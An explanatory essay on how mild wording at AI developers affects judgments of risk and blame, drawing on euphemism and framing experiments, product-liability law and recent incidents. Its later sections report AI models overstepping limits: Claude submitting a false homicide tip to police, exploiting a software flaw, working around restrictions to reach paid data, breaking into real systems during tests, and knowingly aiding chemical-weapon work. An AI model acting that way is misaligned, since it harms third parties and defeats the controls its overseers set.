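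The survey also describes something different from the moral muteness of Bird and Waters' managers. *Moral Muteness*, a definition from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, covers both people who obscure their moral beliefs and people who don't voice them at all. Bird and Waters' typical manager still raises the problem, though in business language, so the company has a chance to act on it, which it doesn't get from a worker who says nothing. The managers also worried about harmony and their standing, while the workers in the survey feared for their careers and their money. Changing the vocabulary would make little difference to people who expect to be punished for raising the subject at all.

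According to Mousicos, 72% of the respondents would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities. If that figure is roughly right, many of the workers who stay silent have not become numb to the danger.

A more informative survey may be coming. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions about their concerns and how their employers manage risk. It plans to verify respondents' employment while keeping them anonymous, and to publish a report.

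### Blunt words at the leading developers

Staff at the largest developers have also used plain language about harm. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report for the US government that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. In July 2026, employees of several companies asked the government in a letter to slow AI development. Vice presidents at Meta and Google supported the letter, according to *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (WFTV, 2026), so the worry is not confined to junior staff.

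Jacob Coxon was blunt about the danger when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the initial stage of building a model. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake.

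Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, though they described the danger in nearly the same words. Euphemism therefore can't explain Hubinger's decision. Stanciuc gives a reason for staying that many researchers share. They see the hazard clearly but expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. This could count as moral justification in Bandura's scheme, and moral justification works in blunt language too. It could also be a correct judgement about the competition. Coxon thought that people sometimes exaggerate the competition. In an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his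 equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he described what can feel like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps to justify pushing ahead.

Hubinger's 10% was about all AI over the next ten years, while Anthropic's September system card called the risk of catastrophic harm from particular models "low". Both statements can be sincere because they cover different things. The contrast shows that people at Anthropic use a restrained vocabulary for products, which are what release decisions are about, and a stark one for the technology as a whole.

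Coxon's testimony about decisions is limited. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure might later "skip steps in the oversight process", and he thought the danger was already evident in recent security incidents, including the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His motives are easier to trust than those of most insiders, because he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, although he still owned some in OpenAI. He also called the word "doom" "kind of silly" and pointed out that serious leaders in the industry talk of human extinction, which suggests that a frightening word can sound silly to the people who hear it most.

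Blunt words about harm are not always evidence of concern. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that sceptics think AI companies talk about threats to humanity partly to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt", and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with his post. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in industry, universities and government to say in their own words what worried them most. The results suggest that existential threats were not a leading concern.

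The setting seems to affect how openly people talk. When Coxon and other former insiders appeared before the New York City Council in October, one former OpenAI researcher warned that safety fixes may be "duct tape that will fall off later". *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was. They may not have known, but companies also have lawyers and investors to consider. Current staff can be frank when nobody will name them. Jasmine Sun has held long, off-the-record interviews with researchers at leading developers and asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Qureshi's summary of the answers is that almost nobody had any idea. The researchers kept building while admitting that mass job losses were coming and that it was a scary time.

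In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could ever be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, but they may not represent the staff as a whole, because alarmed people have more reason to talk to a journalist. Still, employees were arguing in plain terms about whether to release these models, and the question was not yet settled. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. If they do, the cause is more likely to be the models' behavior in internal tests, where both companies had found them hard to contain or control, than the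 way employees talked about them.

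## Do milder words change how people judge an act?

Unlike interviews and surveys, experiments can isolate the effect of a word by describing the same act mildly to some people and bluntly to others. In most such experiments, people judged the act more leniently when it was described mildly. It is less clear whether this applies to people who work every day with both the words and the facts behind them.

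### Pleasant and unpleasant names

In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) asked 1,906 Americans to judge actions from short descriptions. Participants approved of the actions more when the descriptions used an agreeable term, such as "enhanced interrogation", than when they used a disagreeable one, such as "torture". In another pair, which Kara-Yakoubian (2021) quotes in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, Emily worked at "a meat processing plant" or at "a slaughterhouse".

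In the last of the four studies, some participants also received factual details of the event. The wording still affected their approval, but less than it did for participants who had only the short description.

Participants rated both kinds of description as largely true, not as lies, and they thought speakers who used them were more moral and trustworthy than liars. Emily's workplace does process meat, so a listener who knows the facts cannot object that the description is false. In a company, someone who describes a safety problem too mildly would therefore risk less than someone who denied it, and colleagues would have less reason to correct them.

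Walker and colleagues compared pleasant terms with unpleasant ones, so part of the difference may come from the harshness of "slaughterhouse". The comparison does not show how much a mild word reduces concern relative to a neutral one. The people and events were also fictional, and participants did not know who was speaking or what that person stood to gain.

Pacific Standard's *Euphemisms Affect Parents’ Attitudes Toward Corporal Punishment* describes a survey in which 672 adults read about a mother paddling her five-year-old son. They found her action most acceptable when the text called it "spanking" and least acceptable when it called it "beating", with "swatting", "hitting" and "slapping" in between. But people who read "beating" may have imagined harder blows.

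### Bribery, fraud and sewage sludge

*Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* (Stanley and Neck, 2025, *Journal of Applied Psychology*) reports experiments in which 3,081 participants judged other people's bribery and fraud, misconduct of the kind that happens in companies. Participants who read a euphemism for the wrongdoing thought it less severe than those who read its plain name did, and so they were less eager to punish it.

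Stanley and Neck also tried to get participants to reinterpret the euphemisms in plain terms. This reduced the effect, but participants did not adjust their judgements enough to remove it. If readers of system cards behave the same way, a glossary that defines a mild term would undo only part of its influence.

Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2021), in *‘Let’s call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’*, came closer to comparing mild words with neutral ones, because people who tried out the materials found the plain versions much more neutral than the euphemistic ones. The researchers gave 680 people in France six descriptions of ethical or unethical company practices, in plain terms (such as "sewage sludge") or euphemistic ones ("biosolids"). Participants rated each practice from 1 (very unethical) to 7 (very ethical) and said whether they would sign a petition about it. Euphemisms made bad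 practices seem less unethical and good ones more ethical, and most of the euphemisms changed people's willingness to sign.

Euphemisms worked even on people who think companies are hypocrites, although Farrow and colleagues had expected them to fail with this group. An employee's general distrust of management may therefore offer little protection against management's vocabulary.

Farrow and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rittenburg and others (2016) that asked participants both to judge a business action and to say whether they would take it themselves. Participants were more likely to call the action appropriate, and to say they would take it, when it was described euphemistically. What people say they would do in an imaginary case is weak evidence of what they do at work, but it is closer to a release decision than an opinion about a stranger's bribe is.

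Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026), in *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, had 38 participants read about the same violations in plain and in euphemistic words, such as "to lie" and "to conceal", and rate the severity of each from 0 to 5. The plain versions averaged 4.09 and the euphemistic ones 3.61, while similar stories without any violation scored 0.74. The euphemisms therefore moved the rating about a seventh of the way towards that of harmless behaviour, and people still clearly disapproved. A shift of that size would rarely change the verdict on a model that is plainly dangerous or plainly safe, but it could change the verdict on a borderline one.

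The team also recorded participants' brain activity. About half a second after a word appeared, plain words produced a stronger response than euphemisms, at a stage that researchers associate with re-evaluating what a sentence means. The team found no reliable difference at the earlier stage, which reflects how easily people take in a word. Gorodnicheva and colleagues conclude that euphemisms mainly weaken the later evaluation. If so, a manager could fully understand a mildly worded report and still react less strongly to it than to a plain one.

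### Whether the facts stay the same

A person can conceal something by keeping quiet, so "to conceal" does not mean quite the same as "to lie". Similarly, Farrow and colleagues point out that "facilitating payments", unlike "bribes", may suggest that a company paid for a legitimate service. They tried to choose pairs of terms with similar meanings but acknowledge that it is hard to separate a change of tone from a change of content.

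*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, argues that framing effects are "a sensible response to messages that communicate different information". When a developer writes "undesirable responses", a reader may reasonably infer that nothing terrible happened, because the developer would otherwise have chosen a stronger word. That reader is drawing a conclusion from limited evidence rather than becoming numb to harm.

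In experiments by Walker and by Stanley and Neck, giving participants more information reduced the effect of milder words but did not remove it. Full details should remove the effect if inference is the whole explanation. The remaining effect may come from distancing, or participants may have paid more attention to the label than to the explanation that came with it.

In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, people judged 15 moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley. Their judgments differed only slightly when the adjective in the question changed between "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" and "blameworthy". Unlike the experiments on euphemism, this study did not change how the act was described.

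Experiments on euphemism also provide little evidence about abstract terms, which make up much of the vocabulary of AI risk. According to construal level theory, a well-known theory in psychology, people think more abstractly about things that feel distant, and thinking abstractly makes things feel more distant. This would explain why "additional expected harm" might trouble a reader less than "more deaths". But *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that 19 of 20 published studies of the theory failed to replicate when researchers repeated them with 6,513 participants in total. Abstract risk terms may still make harm feel more distant, but the theory is now poor support for that claim.

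### One game, two names

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. A player always gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had people play several rounds under identical rules, but called it the "Wall Street Game" for some players and the "Community Game" for others.

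Liberman and colleagues tested the effect of a game's name in two experiments, one with American college students and the other with Israeli pilots and their instructors. Players cooperated more, both in the first round and overall, when the game was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street Game". According to Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), most players also finished with fewer points under the "Wall Street" name. People asked to predict the players' choices from the players' reputations failed to distinguish those who cooperated from those who defected, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

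This is the best evidence that a label can change what people do, as well as what they think of others. The underestimate also means that employees who sincerely say their company's vocabulary doesn't affect its decisions may be wrong.

However, neither name is a euphemism for a harm, and each also leads players to expect certain behaviour from the other person. Someone who expects a "Wall Street" partner to defect may defect in self-defence, with no change in their moral standards. The closest parallel at an AI developer is probably the word "race", which implies that competitors will press ahead whatever the company does, whereas a term such as "residual risk" implies nothing about competitors.

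### "She ignited the napkin"

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, tested sentences that leave out the person who caused an accident. They gave 236 Stanford students a story about Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a fire as she leaves a restaurant. Some read "She had ignited the napkin!" and others read "The napkin had ignited!" The sentences about the tablecloth and the carpet differed in the same way.

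Students who read the version with "she" rated Mrs Smith's blame at 4.83 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, while those who read the agentless version rated it at 4.01. The first group also thought she should pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, on average, and the second group $689. Each difference is about half a standard deviation, which means that roughly 70% of those who read the agentless version blamed her less than the average reader of the "she" version did.

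In a second study, 179 students also learned how much blame an independent panel had assigned to Mrs Smith. Those who read the version with "she" still made her pay more, $731 against $578. But the panel's verdict mattered much more than the grammar. Students made her pay $426 on average when the panel assigned low blame and $974 when it assigned high blame.

The third study used an event that almost all of its 589 participants had heard of, the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Participants read either that "he unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" or that "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore". Those who read the first version assigned Timberlake 39% of the blame, compared with 30% among those who read the second, and proposed an average fine that was 53% higher. Some participants also watched a video of the incident,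 before or after reading about it, but the wording influenced them about as much as it influenced those who only read.

*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated both restaurant experiments, with plans published in advance. The original results held for native English speakers in the United States. Among Croatian students, the agentless version reduced blame by less and did not change how much they said the person should pay. Posavec's *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame* then tested a wider range of accidents in Croatian and found an effect on blame for only some of them. The effect in English therefore looks reliable for this story, but it may depend on the language and the kind of accident.

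These experiments also tested a narrower grammatical difference than the one in many AI documents. Fausey and Boroditsky used sentences such as "the napkin ignited", in which the thing seems to act by itself. The equivalent in an incident report would be "the safeguard failed" instead of "we released a safeguard that didn't work". Anthropic's phrase "could be misused" is in the passive voice, which still implies that somebody does the misusing.

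Outside the laboratory, it is harder to establish whether wording causes people to judge an act differently. Fausey and Boroditsky studied trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Courts convicted in 76% of cases whose records contained "broke it" and in 70% of those with "it broke". In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee found similar links between grammar and blame in more than 22,000 posts on a forum where users decide whether the writer was in the wrong. But guilty people may simply have done things that are naturally described in sentences that name who did them.

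There is direct evidence that people's judgement of an act can shape how they describe it. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* reports a study in which participants watched an event and then described it in their own words. Those who thought the damage was intentional more often wrote sentences that named the person as the cause. Within one company, judgement could shape wording and wording could shape judgement. An engineer who already thinks an incident was nobody's fault might write "the safeguard failed", and that sentence might then influence a manager who did not see the incident.

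### From strangers to staff

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers. They read a few lines about a stranger, made one judgement and had nothing at stake. Staff at an AI developer know the subject, judge their own company's work, and make similar judgements repeatedly.

Employees' knowledge of the details should weaken the effect of milder words, as details did in Walker and colleagues' study. The students in Fausey and Boroditsky's study also gave more weight to the panel's verdict than to the grammar. But an engineer who ran a test has seen the model's output, while the executive who approves the release may have read only a summary. If wording changes judgements at an AI developer, it probably does so most among senior people, who are furthest from the evidence and have the most power over the decision.

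Intelligence or a habit of careful thought may not protect people much from the influence of euphemism. Gorodnicheva and colleagues expected participants who enjoy effortful thinking to be less susceptible. They found no such relationship, although a sample of 38 could easily miss a moderate one.

It is less clear how mild words affect staff who are judging their own work. They already have reasons to see a release favourably, such as pride, deadlines and shares in the company. A mild word might then add little, because they would judge the release leniently anyway. Or it might affect them more than it would a stranger, because it gives them a respectable way to express a conclusion they want to reach. Studies of third parties, such as Stanley and Neck's, can't show which is true.

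### What happens when a word becomes familiar

A euphemism might lose its mildness with repeated use. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls this the euphemism treadmill. As the Cato Institute explains the idea, people's feelings about the old word pass to its replacement because a new name does not change their concept of the thing.

One popular euphemism now leads people to judge those it describes more negatively than the word it replaced. Gernsbacher, Raimond and colleagues (2016), in *“Special needs” is an ineffective euphemism*, asked 530 adults to choose between imaginary people, for example as room-mates. Participants ranked a person last 40.4% of the time if the description mentioned "special needs", 33.4% if it mentioned "a disability" and 26.6% if it mentioned neither. Participants with a personal connection to disability, such as relatives and friends of disabled people, reacted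 about equally to the two terms. They may have responded to what they knew about disability rather than to the term used, and experts might respond to their own jargon in the same way.

Some milder words keep their effect even after a lifetime of use. Meat eaters know that beef comes from cows. Yet the University of Oslo's *The meat paradox* reports that Kunst and Hohle found people less willing to eat meat when a menu said "cow" and "pig" instead of "beef" and "pork". Some of that reaction may have been surprise, because "cow" is a strange word to find on a menu. A manager who started writing "people killed" in risk reports might likewise get attention at first and lose it once colleagues got used to the phrase.

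The euphemism treadmill probably depends on how often people encounter what a word refers to. A researcher who works with "reward hacking" regularly sees models cheat on tests, so the phrase can take on the annoyance or alarm that cheating causes. The same researcher has probably never seen a death that resulted from "uplift", so that word can become completely familiar without gaining emotional force from experience of the harm. Familiarity may therefore weaken the distancing effect of terms for faults that staff observe, but entrench it for terms that refer to disasters they have never seen.

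A group can also have social reasons to keep using its own terms. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) compared politically loaded phrases, such as "expand voting rights" and "reduce election security", with a neutral description of the same changes to voting rules. American partisans considered speakers who used their own side's phrase more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who used the neutral one, and they distrusted speakers who used the other side's phrase. AI developers' jargon is less partisan, but if colleagues trust people who speak as they do, employees have a reason to avoid blunt words beyond those that Bird and Waters found among managers.

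## Whom do "misuse" and "unintended behaviour" make responsible?

Calling something "misuse" accuses somebody of doing wrong, so the term isn't a euphemism. "Unintended behaviour" is milder, and when a developer uses it of a model, it puts the blame on the model. Either term could affect a company's decisions by taking the blame off its staff, even if the harm still sounds serious.

The word "misuse" is much older than AI. Lawyers, engineers and AI policy researchers use it in different senses, only some of which excuse the company.

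### "Misuse" in law, engineering and AI policy

In American law, a company that sells a defective product can owe compensation to people the product injures, even if the company was careful. One possible defence is that the customer misused the product. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of the law, a seller is not liable if, for example, a customer gets hurt knocking a bottle against a radiator to get the cap off.

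Courts later asked whether the company could have foreseen the misuse. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision had thrust the steering mechanism into a driver's head, and General Motors argued that cars are not made for colliding. A federal appeals court replied that carmakers can foresee collisions and must take reasonable care to make them less harmful. Under California's current standard jury instructions, a company that uses misuse as a defence must prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Juries can divide the fault between the company and the user, so more predictable misuse can still reduce the compensation.

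Engineers have to deal with misuse before anyone gets hurt. International safety standards define "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, including children's. If workers are likely to reach into a running press to clear a jam, the designer should, under the machinery standard ISO 12100, first try to remove the danger, then add guards, and rely on warnings only for any that remains. The European Union's AI Act has a similar definition and makes such misuse part of the risk assessment for "high-risk" systems.

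A company in court cites misuse to show that it owes nothing, but raising misuse in a design review gives the company more work.

In AI policy, misuse usually means deliberate wrongdoing, such as using a model to plan an attack. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) observed that people tended to sort the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents (unintended harm caused by a system). The paper criticised both categories for drawing attention to the last step before the harm, either a person's act or a system's failure. It added a structural category for the conditions that make harm more likely, such as competition that rewards companies for taking risks.

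One event can fit all three. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's own emergency braking to be off whenever the software was driving, and federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

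### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They believe that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling them, according to the encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*. Four of the seven claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* concern the product itself, alleging defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The parents call the death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices", as quoted by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, and a company cannot easily call a predictable result of its own design unforeseeable.

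OpenAI answered in November, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of risk factors that predated his use of it by several years. OpenAI also blamed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen's death* quotes the filing. Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (2025) adds that the company cited its terms of use, which forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its protections or use it for self-harm.

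The list appears to be the work of lawyers who want to keep every defence available. Defendants can lose a defence they fail to raise in time, so they often raise several that do not fit together well. The list is therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI's staff think about the death.

"Unforeseeable" is the hardest item on the list to defend. OpenAI's terms prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, and companies don't usually prohibit uses they haven't imagined. If the chatbot urged Raine more than 100 times to seek help, OpenAI had presumably prepared it for such conversations. But foreseeing a danger does not by itself put a company at fault. Without using the word "misuse", OpenAI could argue that it expected some users to be suicidal, took reasonable precautions, and did not cause this death.

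"Misuse" also sounds harsher here than its legal meaning. In AI policy, the person who misuses a model is typically an attacker who hurts somebody else, but in this case the user was a child, and he was the one who died. Misuse in product law doesn't require bad intent, but a reader who knows only the policy sense could think OpenAI is accusing him of it. Blaming the victim is one of Bandura's eight mechanisms of moral disengagement, though it applies here only if OpenAI did wrong. The parents have asked a court to decide that, and the case was still in progress in March 2026.

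### When the model is the one who acts

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts what its model Claude did into four categories, and the description of each begins with "Claude". For example, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and it worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee.

Another category is submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip saying it recalled someone "matching the description" in the area, though the page gave no description.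 The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

The police described the same event in a statement. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) includes parts of it, and Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) includes longer excerpts.

| | Anthropic | Philadelphia police |
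|---|---|---|
| The event | Claude "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have" | A "false homicide tip" |
| Its seriousness | "Minimal real-world impact" | Police safeguards limited the impact but "do not diminish the seriousness" |
| The people affected | No customer data involved, as far as the company knew | "Real victims, grieving families and investigators" |
| The cause | Mostly "persistence", though Claude was probably just producing example content here | An AI system that presented invented information as a person's |
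| The remedy | Better monitoring and containment | "The company must strengthen its safeguards" |

"A sensitive form" is the more abstract description, since it could also mean a tax return. But the police also described the AI system as the one that acted. They differed from Anthropic mainly by mentioning the families and addressing their demand to the company. The headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, uses a much blunter verb than Anthropic's report, but it still describes the AI agents as the ones that acted.

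"Unintended" is surely accurate, because nobody at Anthropic wanted to mislead the police. But as with misuse, it matters more whether the company could have foreseen what happened. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A company that sends a model to carry out tasks on random live websites can expect it to find forms. The category implies that Claude should not have submitted this one, even though, according to the body of the report, no instruction prohibited it.

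The category "unintended model actions" is still defensible, because people know without instructions that they shouldn't invent evidence about a killing, and a developer needs to know when its model does so anyway. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) also describes a separate incident in which Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. The model seems more at fault there. The category covers both incidents, so readers have to look at the instructions to see how responsible Anthropic was for each.

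Anthropic's mild language did not prevent a strong response. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the company called the impact minimal but still cut off live web access for all its internal tests. The US government also treated the matter as the companies' responsibility. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the incidents prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems.

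Wording also cannot explain most of the two-month delay that the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, so the company could not have played it down before then. Anthropic told the police nine or ten days later, and said it had done so as soon as its technical review was complete.

Anthropic's accounts of some earlier incidents show why it matters which cause a company names. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in July the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In a September assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, it called Claude's actions "misaligned", though "within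 a narrow scope". When researchers edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. A company could respond to the first cause by closing the connection and to the second by training the model differently, but if it accepted only one explanation, it would leave part of the problem in place.

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that describing AI in human terms blurs who is responsible. If a law says that "AI makes a decision", readers may overlook the people who chose the training data, set the thresholds and decided to act on the output. Brookings advises lawmakers to name the developer, the deployer and the operator. For example, they could write that a particular contractor uses face-matching software from a particular developer, with defined thresholds, rather than that AI verifies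 identity.

By that standard, Anthropic might have written, "We told Claude to carry out tasks on real websites without forbidding it to submit forms, and it sent the police a false tip." This sentence includes both what the model did and what the company did. "We sent the police a false tip" would be less informative, because an engineer could not tell whether a person or the model had made the tip up. Brookings also does not test whether clearer wording changes who pays or who fixes the problem. The experiments on agentless sentences don't settle this either, because their sentences left out the person who caused an accident without naming a machine instead.

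### Seventy-five safety documents

A single report may be untypical, but *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, looked for such patterns in 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "responsibility" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results for each company. Most were policy updates or opinion pieces. Two of the researchers developed a set of codes together, and one then applied it to all the documents.

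De and colleagues distinguish responsibility, the duty to prevent future harm, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies wrote a lot about responsibility and assigned it widely. They described their own tests and safety committees. They expected users to obey rules such as Google's policy on prohibited uses, and not to trust a model's output more than it deserved. They also expected governments to regulate, though Anthropic wanted the rules to be "surgical" and Google warned that the wrong approach to liability "might place unfair blame". De and colleagues found that the companies were less clear about who would face consequences when a model hurt someone.

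The documents also contain evidence that developers do not simply shift blame. Google wrote that it is ultimately "companies and developers who are at the frontline of defense from bad actors". Google attributes the harm to bad actors but gives companies the main duty to prevent it.

OpenAI wrote that it could not predict all the good uses of its technology, "nor all the ways people will abuse it". De and colleagues think that this emphasis on unpredictability gives companies leeway for failures. It could help a company argue that some misuse was unforeseeable. But no company can predict every use, and one that claimed to would be harder to believe. Admitting that surprises will happen may also strengthen the case for testing longer or releasing to fewer people first.

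The search terms included "responsibility", so it is unsurprising that the documents discuss it. Their vagueness about accountability is more informative, because "accountability" was also a search term. However, the researchers had no comparison group. Airlines and drug companies may also say little about liability in blog posts, because contracts, statutes and courts decide who pays. The analysis covers how companies address the public, so it can't establish that their staff feel less responsible at work.

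### What the word is good for

Sometimes "misuse" identifies a real wrongdoer. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI's foundation, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her friends, family and clients. If her account is true, "misuse" fairly describes what he did. But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she also alleges ChatGPT encouraged his delusions and let him produce convincing documents faster and in greater volume than he otherwise could have. His guilt would not settle whether the developer should have prevented some of the harm.

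The word "misuse" also separates problems that need different safeguards. A model that obeyed every user perfectly would be an ideal tool for a terrorist. A developer can make such misuse harder by training the model to refuse, checking who its customers are and suspending accounts. None of these measures would have stopped Claude from sending the false tip, because no malicious customer was involved.

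Anthropic has used the distinction to organise its safety work. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's safety framework had until then come into force mainly for "high-stakes human misuse". The report therefore covered harm caused largely by a model's own actions and left out cases in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role (Anthropic, 2025). Having two categories helped the company see that it had done less about harm caused by models' own actions.

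Some harm involves both misuse and unintended behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that two of its models showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" when they operated a computer. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company as saying this included "knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapon development". A user asked for help with a crime, and the model recognised it as one and helped anyway. If one team handles misuse and another handles misalignment, each could assume the other is handling such a case.

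Finally, the word "misuse" can commit a developer to anticipating abuse. In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called the step precautionary and had not yet determined that the model had passed the relevant threshold. Here "misuse" meant what it means to a machine designer, a predictable danger that the company had to plan for. A developer that publicly lists such misuses will also find it harder to argue in court that they were unforeseeable.

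### When the word shifts blame

"Misuse" shifts blame away from a company when the company treats the user's act as the whole explanation for a harm, and "unintended behaviour" does the same when the explanation stops at the model. This is easiest after someone has been hurt, because the company then has a legal and perhaps an emotional interest in placing the blame elsewhere. A company can also shift blame in advance by banning a dangerous use in its terms and doing nothing else, which gives it a rule to cite later without making the product safer.

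Neither term shifts blame if the company also says what it could have foreseen and what it did about it. Anthropic partly did so in October when it disclosed the gap in its instructions. A developer could check whether its incident reports describe its own role in the cause as well as in the remedy.

So far, neither term is known to have changed a decision by making staff feel less responsible. OpenAI's lawyers wrote "misuse" in November 2025, after the company had made the design choices that Raine's parents object to, so the filing can't have influenced those choices. It could affect later designs if staff come to see a suicidal teenager's conversations mainly as a breach of the terms of use rather than as something the product has to handle safely.

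## Does the form of a risk estimate change what people decide?

An AI developer can state the same risk estimate as a percentage, a number of people, or a word such as "unlikely". Psychologists have tested the effect of such choices since the early 1980s. In experiments on euphemism, a milder word can also change the facts being described. Using numbers avoids this weakness, because anyone can check that saving 200 people out of 600 means losing 400.

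### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first programme.

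Another 155 people read about the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme.

Both programmes save 200 people on average, and it is reasonable to prefer either the certainty or the gamble. But the preference should not depend on whether the text mentions the survivors or the dead, and here changing the wording shifted people's choices by 50 percentage points.

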